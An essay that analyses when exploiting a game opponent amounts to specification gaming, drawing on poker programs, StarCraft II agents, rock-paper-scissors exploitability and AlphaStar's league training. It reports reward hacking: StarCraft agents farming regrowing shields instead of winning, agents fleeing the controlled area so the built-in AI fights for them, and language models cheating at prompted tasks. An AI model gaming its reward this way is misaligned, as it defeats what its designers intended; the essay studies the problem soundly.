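# When exploiting an opponent counts as specification gaming

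## Exploitation in games and specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving what the task's designer intended. Most known examples come from machine learning, where a program searches for ways to raise a score and finds one that its programmer did not anticipate. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

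Specification gaming is harder to identify in competitive games, because the agent is supposed to find weaknesses and use them. A chess player who notices that an opponent plays endgames badly, and trades pieces to reach one, has found an exploit, and nobody considers this a fault. An exploit that nobody planned is the usual sign of specification gaming, but it is weak evidence of it when a program plays against an opponent. We need a further criterion to tell whether the exploit was good play or the result of a fault in how people set the task.

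### Libratus and the StarCraft agents

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers and sorts them by kind. It lists Libratus, a program that beat four leading poker professionals in January 2017, under superhuman performance. It lists a team of agents that learned to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II under reward hacking, which it treats as another name for specification gaming.

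Libratus played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Human players size their bets by the pot, the money already wagered on the hand. Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled in an interview that with $100 in the pot, a human might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000, and a professional holding the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing. Brown took the experts' struggles as a sign that Libratus was playing well, and professionals have since adopted these "overbets".

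The StarCraft agents fought soldiers of the Protoss race, whose shields absorb damage before their health drops and regrow if nobody hits them for a while. The agents learned to knock the shields down, wait for them to regrow, and knock them down again, even when they could have killed the enemy. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on this benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the behaviour maximised the agents' reward and was obviously poor play.

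Each program profited from something about its opponent and surprised people, yet one result counts as an achievement and the other as a failure. That classification looks right, but the anecdote makes Libratus seem to exploit its opponents more than it did. Dharna and colleagues draw the lesson that a strong enough AI system will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game. Brown and Sandholm (2018), who built Libratus, describe it differently in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. They explain that learning programs for games have typically modelled the opponent, looked for mistakes such as folding too often, and exploited them, which leaves the programs open to exploitation too. For that reason, they write, "to a first approximation, Libratus did not perform opponent exploitation".

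In a public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series* (2017), Sandholm and Brown added that Libratus kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even after the players had revealed them. It bet anywhere from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, while humans mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot. It did use the bet sizes the professionals favoured each day, working out better responses to some of them overnight. This repaired gaps in its own play and would have helped against any opponent. Libratus therefore profited from the professionals' trouble with enormous bets without having searched for that weakness.

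### What each program's score measured

The two cases differ first in the score. Libratus learned from the game's payoffs, the numbers players receive when a game ends. In poker, these are the chips won or lost, and heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, meaning one player wins what the other loses. Libratus worked out its basic plan by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. After a simulated hand, the algorithm compared what each available action would have earned with the average for that decision. It added the difference to a running total for the action, called its "regret", and from then on chose actions with high regret more often.

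Brown and Sandholm chose most of the bet sizes, largely round fractions and multiples of the pot that earlier poker programs had used. Self-play determined when to use each one, based only on chips won or lost. An enormous bet stayed in the strategy only if it did well against an opponent that was improving at the same rate. Libratus won the match by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets, was $100, so this came to $14.70 a hand, or about $1.8 million in play money over 120,000 hands.

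In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) state that the goal of their benchmark is to win as large a share of the battles as possible. The StarCraft agents learned from a stand-in for that goal, the benchmark's default reward, which gives points for damaging and killing enemy soldiers and a bonus for winning the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but recommend the default so that researchers can compare results. They have a default of this kind because a team that starts out moving at random hardly ever wins, so a reward for winning alone gives it almost nothing to learn from. Points for damage give it useful feedback much sooner. Researchers call the use of such intermediate rewards reward shaping.

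Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to mean everything that determines what an agent will learn to do, including the reward, the training environment and any shaping rewards. Libratus's reward was what its builders cared about, while the reward in the StarCraft benchmark was mostly a proxy that usually correlates with what its builders cared about.

The gap matters because the two can come apart by an unlimited amount. A team that wins a battle collects a fixed sum for the enemies' health, for the kills and for the victory. Call that sum *B*. A team that leaves the enemies alive collects *S* points each time their shields regrow, and can do so *n* times before the clock runs out. Farming the shields pays better than finishing the fight as soon as

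$$nS > B.$$

*n* grows with the length of the battle but *B* does not, so if the time limit is long enough, the agents can always gain more reward from the shields than from the bonus for winning. The benchmark counts a battle that reaches the time limit as a defeat, but the agents lose only that bonus.

Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) saw this happen during training when they tested a new learning algorithm, MA-Trace, on the benchmark's fourteen scenarios (*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). One scenario pits three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close quarters. The sound tactic is to shoot, run when the Zealots come near, and shoot again. After a short period of training, the team was winning almost every battle. Then the average reward rose sharply while the win rate fell and became erratic.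 The median final win rate over ten runs was zero, while three of the five rival algorithms won 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

A win rate of zero could also mean that the agents had failed to learn, which is the more likely explanation for another algorithm in the table that scored zero here and on most of the other hard scenarios. The MA-Trace result is identifiable as specification gaming because the agents already knew how to win before further training on the reward led them to stop winning.

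The fault has a known repair. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions in each situation, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". That means roughly the following. Give every state of the battle a number Φ, for instance the total damage the enemy is carrying at that moment, and reward the agents at each step for the change in Φ. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, the payments over a whole battle then add up to

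$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

which depends only on where the battle starts and ends. Knocking down a shield earns points, the regrowth takes them away again, and the cycle is worth nothing. The default reward paid for the first half of the cycle and charged nothing for the second.

The same problem occurs in the full game of StarCraft II, where players also build bases and raise armies. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that set the game up as a research problem, offers two rewards: the result of the match, which it calls "the real reward that we care about", and the running score built in by the game's publisher, Blizzard. The Blizzard score is not zero-sum, and it tracks winning only to some extent. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent trained on this score could pass up the attack on the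 enemy base that gave it the best chance to win, while still improving its score. In the same experiments, rewarding only wins and losses worked well against an easy opponent but rather poorly against a hard one, which shows why people still use proxy rewards.

An agent with a stand-in reward is not always gaming, though, when it takes advantage of its opponent. In another scenario from the same study by Zawalski and colleagues, the agents command six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, too many to fight in the open. The benchmark's designers suggested holding a narrow passage, where numbers matter less. MA-Trace found a different strategy, in which one or two Zealots lure most of the enemy to the far side of the map and die there while the rest hide in a corner. After killing the decoys, the Zerglings stand idle, and the hidden Zealots attack from behind and kill them one at a time. The median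 win rate was 91 per cent.

No competent human commander would stand idle like that. The enemy follows a fixed script that the game's makers wrote by hand, and the ambush depends on a flaw in it. The algorithm, the kind of opponent and the reward were the same as in the shield case, and the agents again used a quirk of the enemy that nobody had pointed out to them. Zawalski and colleagues present the ambush as an interesting strategy and the shield farming as undesired behaviour, and the obvious difference between the two is that the ambush wins battles.

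Specification gaming is more often called "reward hacking" when the objective is a reward used in training, as it was in all of these cases. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also use the term when a language model cheats at a task given in a prompt. A model may cheat at a game this way even if training never rewarded cheating, so such behavior is not necessarily evidence that the model exploited a training reward.

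### Best responses and exploitability

Game theorists have exact terms for exploiting an opponent, and none of them refers to a designer. A best response is a policy that scores highest against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by switching alone.

Equilibrium policies are especially attractive in two-player zero-sum games because they secure the game's value against every opponent, including one who knows the policy in advance. The value is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee whatever the second does, and the second player can prevent the first from averaging more. Brown described the poker work in these terms in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), the interview from which Dharna and colleagues drew their anecdote. He said that people are good at finding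 weaknesses, so the team looked for a policy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that standard. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain against the policy beyond the value of the game. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it by a formula that, with π for the policy, comes to

$$\varepsilon(\pi)=u_{\text{opp}}\big(\mathrm{BR}(\pi),\,\pi\big)-v_{\text{opp}}.$$

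BR(π) is the opponent's best response to π. The first term is what the opponent earns by playing it, and the second is what the opponent would earn at equilibrium. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) defines the same quantity using the policy's payoff instead of the opponent's, as how much worse the policy does against its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium policy does against its own worst-case opponent.

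Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show all of this. Let a win pay +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The average payoff per round is then:

- for rock, ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0;
- for paper, ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25;
- for scissors, ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25.

The best response is to play paper every time. Any mixture of the three moves earns a weighted average of their payoffs, so no mixture can beat 0.25. But an opponent who notices will switch to scissors and win a full point every round. The equilibrium policy, which plays each move a third of the time, can't be exploited this way because it averages 0 against any opponent. For the same reason, it gains nothing from an opponent who plays badly.

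A player can compromise by playing paper in a random fraction *p* of rounds and choosing each move with probability one third in the rest. The player then gains an average of 0.25*p* a round against the rock-heavy opponent and has an exploitability of *p*.

| Policy | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Average against a best-responding opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
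| Paper in one round out of five, a third of each otherwise | +0.05 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |

For every 0.01 points the player gains against this opponent, a cleverer opponent could win another 0.04 points from the player. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which kind of opponent the player is likely to face.

Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player in poker can profit from an opponent's mistakes. Some moves, such as playing on with a hopeless hand, lose chips even against an equilibrium player who doesn't notice the mistake. Bets of many times the pot give even strong players more chances to make mistakes. This is how Libratus could aim at equilibrium and still win a great deal of money from the professionals' weaknesses without having any model of them.

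Researchers can also use exploitability to test the assumptions built into a program. Some earlier poker programs, when recalculating their play mid-hand, assumed that the opponent would follow the program's own precomputed plan. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of this assumption in small versions of poker where they could compute exploitability exactly. In one game, the assumption raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a method that did not rely on it reduced the figure to about 10. In another, the assumption gave the lowest exploitability of all, so the danger is hard to see from results in a single game.

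All of this applies most clearly to games between two players with opposed interests. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for two-player zero-sum games, and that equilibria are much harder to compute outside them. The paper extends the definition to more players. In a three-player game, however, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a player any particular payoff, because the other two may both depart from the equilibrium at once.

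### When the designers ask for exploitation

Some designers prefer exploiting weak opponents to playing the safe policy. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) argue that equilibrium play wins less than it could against weak opponents, and they train a poker agent to win more. The agent reads the earlier hands against its current opponent. It trains against strong past versions of itself, a wider range of older versions, and deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and others too timid. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker used in research, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the flawed players, while an agent without these additions won about 0.5. In the simpler Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. The agent did about as well against weak players it had not faced in training, and it remained competitive against equilibrium play.

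Caen and colleagues explicitly built the trade-off from the rock-paper-scissors table into the training of their agent, StratFormer. The agent learns to imitate a blend of the equilibrium policy and the best response to the current opponent, with more weight on the best response the more exploitable the opponent is. Caen and colleagues made their weak opponents by skewing only the decisions where the equilibrium policy mixes several actions. Equilibrium play therefore earns almost nothing from them, just as in rock-paper-scissors, and any profit has to come from exploitation.

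Against twelve such opponents, StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play with the same cards. Most of that came from one player who raised at every opportunity, against whom it gained 0.821. It did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play against a player who called slightly too often, and it also lost a little to the equilibrium player. These results suggest that opponents who make only small mistakes are hard to exploit, at least for this agent.

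These agents hunt for weaknesses far more actively than Libratus did, but nobody would accuse them of specification gaming, because their designers wanted them to win chips from flawed players and rewarded them for it. Exploiting an opponent, which concerns the payoffs between two players, is easy to confuse with exploiting a specification. An agent that games its specification exploits a gap between what the designers wrote and what they wanted, and it can do that without an opponent, as the Lego arm did. Similarly, a policy with high exploitability is risky, but it may still be the right one for the task.

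Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from good to bad. Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016, is at the good end, and the upturned Lego block is at the bad end. They concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". In competitive games, winning appears to provide an objective test. Move 37, the overbets and the ambush in the corridor all pass it, while shield farming fails. This seems to support advising designers simply to reward winning, though that advice may be incomplete.

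In another case from the StarCraft benchmark, agents found an exploit even though they were rewarded for winning and earned nothing for damage. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without reward shaping, the rewards climbed and the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their soldiers and fought rather competently. The agents were earning more reward for the right thing, but the researchers still considered this a failure and changed the software to prevent it. What makes an exploit a failure of specification when the score already rewards winning?

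## What the designer wants from a competitive agent

A reward for winning leaves open whom the agent is supposed to beat. Every win rate is an average over particular opponents, usually those the agent trained against, and the designer may care about different ones. Write *u*(π, σ) for the average payoff of a policy π against an opponent who plays σ. Someone who asks an agent to "win" could want it

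- to beat the training opponent σ₀, which calls for a high training score, $T(\pi)=u(\pi,\sigma_0)$;
- to do well against the opponents it will meet later, which calls for a high field average, $F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}[u(\pi,\sigma)]$, where *D* gives the chance of meeting each of them;
- to be hard for anyone to beat, which calls for a high worst case, $W(\pi)=\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$.

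In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's worst-case payoff equals the value of the game minus the policy's exploitability. Equilibrium policies have zero exploitability, so they have the highest possible worst-case payoff.

In some games the choice makes no difference. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every player has a rating *f* and the payoff is simply the difference between two ratings. Putting *u*(π, σ) = *f*(π) − *f*(σ) into the formulas gives

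$$T=f(\pi)-f(\sigma_0),\qquad F=f(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}[f(\sigma)],\qquad W=f(\pi)-\max_{\sigma}f(\sigma).$$

In a transitive game, a policy's expected result against any given opponent is the policy's own rating minus a constant, so policies rank in the same order whichever opponent is used. Rock-paper-scissors is at the other extreme, a cyclic game where wins against some players come with losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other. Where the cyclic part matters, they write, "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear".

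A benchmark built on repeated rock-paper-scissors shows how far the measures can diverge. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) collects 43 programs from two early-2000s tournaments with games of 1,000 throws. It scores each program by its average result against the whole population and by the most that any member of the population could win from it. A program that always plays rock loses 610 points a game on average and all 1,000 to its worst opponent. Uniform random play averages zero and loses about 9 points at worst, which is probably noise. Greenberg, the winner of the second tournament, averages 288 and loses fewer than 4 at worst.

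Random play is the equilibrium here, but it would do badly in a tournament. The measures can also rank two decent programs differently. Phasenbott earns more than Biopic on average (232 points to 196), but it loses 112 points to its worst opponent, while Biopic loses only 37 to its own. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither measure is enough alone. They subtract the worst loss from the average and suggest that other weights may suit other purposes, so a designer who chooses the weights is specifying what the agent is for.

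### When a training score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition that helps here. It compares a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with a true reward, which the designer cares about. Let *J* be the average total that a policy earns under each. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

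$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't score higher by cleaning fewer rooms.

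Suppose an agent trains against the rock-heavy player from the earlier example, who throws rock half the time. If the agent switches from uniform play to always playing paper, its training score rises from 0 to 0.25 and its worst-case score falls from 0 to −1. The training score is therefore hackable if the designer wanted a policy that is hard to beat. The same behavior is correct if the designer only wanted to beat this player, because the training score then measures exactly what the designer wanted.

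Applying the definition to a worst case is an analogy, though. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorems for returns that add up rewards over the situations an agent visits:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here *F*^π(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted, so the return is linear in these counts. A worst case is not linear. In rock-paper-scissors, always rock, always paper and always scissors each have a worst case of −1. If the worst case were linear, an equal mixture of them would also have a worst case of −1, but it has a worst case of 0. The main theorem is that, when an agent may randomise freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof does not cover worst cases. A field average fits the framework better, because the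 random draw of an opponent can count as part of the environment. If the later opponents all favour scissors as heavily as the training opponent favours rock, always paper earns −0.25 against them.

The definition is also very strict, since a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this rules out nearly every proxy, and proposes a threshold instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the proposal to say that a proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and that it is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

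This too carries over only loosely, because a worst case has no move-by-move reward to correlate with anything, but the threshold is still useful. If the designer would otherwise have used uniform play, switching to always playing paper lowers the worst case from 0 to −1. If the alternative was an old agent that always played rock, the worst case was already −1 and has not got worse. Whether always playing paper counts as specification gaming therefore depends partly on what the designer would otherwise have used.

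### Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

Many designers want some profit from weak opponents and some protection against strong ones. The compromise described earlier plays paper in a fraction *p* of rounds and plays uniformly in the rest. It gains 0.25*p* per round and risks losing *p*, so a designer who can tolerate a worst case of −1/3 could set *p* to 1/3 and gain 1/12 of a point per round.

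This turns out to be a bad bargain. The mixture still throws scissors in two rounds out of nine, and scissors is the worst throw against this player. Suppose that the agent instead plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. It averages +2/3 against rock and −1/3 against either paper or scissors, so its worst case is again −1/3. Its gain from the rock-heavy player is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16,$$

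twice as much for the same risk.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a practical way to compute policies of this kind, which they call restricted Nash responses. The method takes a model of the opponent and finds an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *q* and may do anything the rest of the time. The agent's strategy in that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium policy when *q* is 0 and a best response to the model when *q* is 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a *q* of 0.8 yields the mixture of rock and paper above. If *q* is below two thirds, the opponent can choose freely often enough to cancel its own bias, and the response is uniform play.

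Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted response with exploitability ε earns at least as much against the model as any other policy whose exploitability is ε or less. In the modified game, the opponent's free play already hurts the restricted response as much as possible. Any other policy that is at least as safe would do no worse against that free play. If it also earned more against the model, it would be a better response to the restricted opponent, so the restricted response could not be part of an equilibrium.

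They tested the idea in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, where the size of each bet is fixed. One of their opponents was A60, a failed poker program with enormous weaknesses. Winnings in the table are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. They chose *q* so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in a simplified version of the game.

| Policy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs | Worst result against any of the seven |
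|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | +7 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | +93 | +51 | 0 |

The near-equilibrium policy is one of the seven, so its row includes a zero for the match against itself. Johanson and colleagues report averages over all eight opponents of 78 for the restricted response, 56 for the near-equilibrium policy and −142 for the best response. The restricted response's lead comes entirely from the match against A60. On these figures, it is the best of the three if roughly 8 to 23 per cent of the hands are against A60. Below that range the near-equilibrium policy earns more, and above it the best response does. Even complete results therefore can't establish which program is best unless we know which opponents it will play.

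A restricted response accepts some risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows that an agent can exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game on average over a whole match when the opponent gives "gifts", meaning that the opponent's strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. This disproved Ganzfried and Sandholm's own earlier conjecture that such exploitation was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

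Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Every strategy averages zero against uniform play, so every strategy is a best response to it, and any attempt to exploit the rock-heavy player risks the agent's own guarantee. Gifts become possible if the game adds a fourth move that loses a point to each of the other three. Uniform play over rock, paper and scissors is still an equilibrium, and an opponent who uses the new move gives the agent a point.

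One of the algorithms keeps a running total of such gifts, starting at zero. After each round, it adds whatever the opponent gave away and subtracts whatever the agent lost. The agent plays its equilibrium policy until the total is at least the exploitability of the best response to its model of the opponent, then plays that best response. In the four-move game, a single gift is enough for the agent to play always paper for one round. If the opponent answers with scissors, the total returns to zero and the agent goes back to uniform play. The opponents that Caen and colleagues built for StratFormer are close to the case without gifts, so an agent that takes no risk can win very little from them.

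Nobody has an exact equilibrium for large games, so Jeary and Turrini measure safety from the worst case of the agent's starting policy instead of from the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar standard, under which exploiting an opponent should not leave the agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

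*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent whose user sets a risk budget in advance. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations, and treats a habit as a weakness only once the statistical evidence separates it clearly from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response to those habits and works out exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win against that response. The agent plays the response only if that amount is within the budget.

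Against one opponent with many small biases, the restricted response at *q* = 0.5 captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. Across 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the method earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for enough evidence to exploit the opponent fully. It stayed within budget throughout, while a simple mixture of equilibrium and best response based on the same evidence reached 13.6 times the budget. The simple mixture in rock-paper-scissors had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

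If the opponent model is wrong, the agent wins less, but its worst case stays within the budget because the check does not use the model. The exact check needs a game small enough to search completely, and in a larger version of Leduc the agent often ran out of hands before it had enough evidence to act. The guarantee covers only average losses, so an agent within its budget can still lose more than that in a single session.

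### Agents that fit their training partners

These methods assume that the designer knows about the trade-off. In many experiments, two agents learn side by side, and the scores they reach together can be a misleading measure of how well each has learned to play.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a quantity they call joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing nothing but the random seed. Then they had agents from different runs play each other. If *D̄* is the average score of agents that trained together and *Ō* is the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

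$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In laser tag, two agents move around a small maze and score a point each time they hit the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, the average score fell from 30.44 to 20.03, or 34.2 per cent, when agents played with others they had not trained with. On two larger maps, where the agents could see less of the game, the losses were 62.5 and 71.7 per cent. All of these agents had learned the same game in the same way, so the drop is hard to explain except by familiarity with a particular partner. Scores barely fell in two other games, where the agents collected apples or walked to a destination and had little need to react to each other.

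Lanctot and colleagues reduced the problem by training agents against a mixture of earlier policies instead of one current partner. Losses in laser tag fell to 5.5, 8.2 and 15.0 per cent. On the smallest map, agents trained this way did slightly worse with their own partners (28.20) but much better with strangers (26.63).

The scores here add up both players' points, so a lower score means the two agents made fewer hits between them. It doesn't show which agent won. No one found a clever trick that the agents were using, either. Lanctot and colleagues call the effect overfitting, which seems a better term than specification gaming, even though the agents satisfied the literal objective without becoming the general players a designer would probably want. The aims conflicted again in Leduc poker, where the same approach won more from a fixed set of opponents than neural fictitious self-play,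 a rival method, but produced more exploitable policies.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) gave different agents different aims when they trained AlphaStar, a program that learned the full game of StarCraft II. They trained a "league" of twelve agents for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, which would later play against people. Three were main exploiters, which played only against the main agents and looked for flaws in them. The other six were league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a further opponent, which produced almost 900 players.

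All of these agents learned from match results, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with some guidance from human games. Vinyals and colleagues state that the kinds of agent differed only in whom they played, when the system saved copies of them, and how often it reset them to their starting point. The designers expressed their different aims mainly through their choice of opponents.

A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents, even if its strategy would have lost badly to any other player. DeepMind's own account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. A main exploiter that wins with a fragile trick has done what its designers wanted, but a main agent that relies on the same trick has not, even though both get the same reward for winning.

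In half of their games, the main agents faced past players, chosen less often the more likely the agents were to beat them and never if the agents always beat them. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent which maximises its average win rate can ignore a rare strategy that beats it. Concentrating on the hardest opponents pushes the agent to do well even in its worst matchups.

The exploiters seem to have helped. In a smaller experiment, the main agents reached an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The main exploiters became less successful over the full run, which suggests that the main agents had fewer easily exploited flaws left. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved on this design by giving each exploiter a specific goal, and reports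 that such exploiters are much better at spotting weaknesses.

In the final test, the main agents played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. This result is impressive, but it reflects average performance against a field of opponents. Most of those opponents did not know they were playing a program, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. One professional, Grzegorz Komincz, said that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

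### Can designers state the aim in advance?

An obvious objection to relying so heavily on what designers want is that they often find out what they want only when they see the exploit. Few teams specify a distribution of opponents or an acceptable level of losses before training. They see an agent win in a strange way, dislike it, and say they had wanted a robust player all along. "Specification gaming" would then mean little more than an exploit that someone found embarrassing.

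The history of these projects partly supports the objection. DeepMind developed the league only after finding that practicing against past versions of themselves was not enough to make agents strong. Foerster's team watched the battles and realized it didn't want soldiers running off the map. And if Balduzzi and colleagues are right that cyclic games have no clear objective, there may have been no definite aim to discover.

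However, designers can commit themselves beforehand by choosing test opponents and keeping them out of training. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues built two adaptive poker players, each of which chose among four prepared counter-strategies during a match. One player had best responses to four training opponents, and the other had restricted responses to the same four. Both then faced two programs that other people had written independently for a poker competition. The player with restricted responses won more from these programs than a near-equilibrium policy did, while the player with best responses did poorly. It was clear from these results that the best responses had failed to generalise, without relying on anyone's feelings about them afterwards.

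The rock-paper-scissors tournaments worked in a similar way. The organiser told entrants in advance that the field would include weak programs, so an entrant who submitted uniform random play had little reason to object to the result. Vinyals and colleagues also held back a set of agents that followed particular human strategies and used them to check the main agents' progress.

An aim can also exist before anyone writes it down. A team that builds a poker program for next month's competition has a field of opponents in mind, and its plans are evidence of what it wanted. The objection is right when there was neither a test nor a planned use. In those cases, the exploit helped the designers decide what they wanted, so it was not a failure to meet an aim they already had.

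Test opponents measure an agent's average performance against the field much better than its worst case. Someone who had only seen rock and paper would conclude that paper is the stronger move, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any finite population may be missing its own equivalent of scissors. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, the most damaging opponent within the population won 316 points a game on average. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new programs to beat each member, the figure rose to 420, so the fixed test set had revealed about three quarters of the weakness. Even 420 is a lower limit, since a better learner might have won more. A designer who wants an agent that nobody can beat has to keep searching for opponents that can beat it, as researchers later did with Go programs.

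Testing against new opponents can also miss faults that don't depend on the opponent. Foerster's agents won by leaving the fighting to the game's built-in AI. The researchers objected to this way of winning, but the agents might well have passed a test against new enemies too.

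## Permitted means: rules, conventions and cheating

A reward for winning usually depends only on how the game ends. *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) distinguishes a game's end state from winning, calling the first the pre-lusory goal and the second the lusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game). The pre-lusory goal is a state of affairs that anyone can describe without mentioning the game, such as having a golf ball in a hole or crossing a line ahead of other runners. The lusory goal is to win, which requires reaching that state through permitted means. Suits gives the example of shooting a boxer through the head, which would keep him down for a count of ten but would not win the match. Similarly, a runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first without winning the race.

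Scoring software generally checks only whether the pre-lusory goal was reached. The StarCraft benchmark awards a win when the enemy soldiers are dead, no matter who commanded the troops that killed them. Foerster's team wanted its agents to win in Suits's sense, by fighting. A designer who asks for wins usually also has a set of permitted means in mind, and an agent can violate that part of the designer's aim while winning every game. It is hard to say what belongs to the set because designers rarely write it out.

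### The argument that the rules settle it

One answer is that an agent may do anything the rules allow, so it can never do wrong by exploiting its opponent. The argument goes as follows:

1. The rules of a game define what the game is.
2. Whatever the rules allow is a permitted means of winning.
3. The rules of competitive games allow players to exploit their opponents' choices.
4. Exploiting an opponent is therefore always legitimate.

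This argument gives the right answer about Libratus's enormous bets and the Zealots' ambush, and it protects surprising play from people who object to a tactic mainly because they lost to it. But all three of its premises are weaker than they seem.

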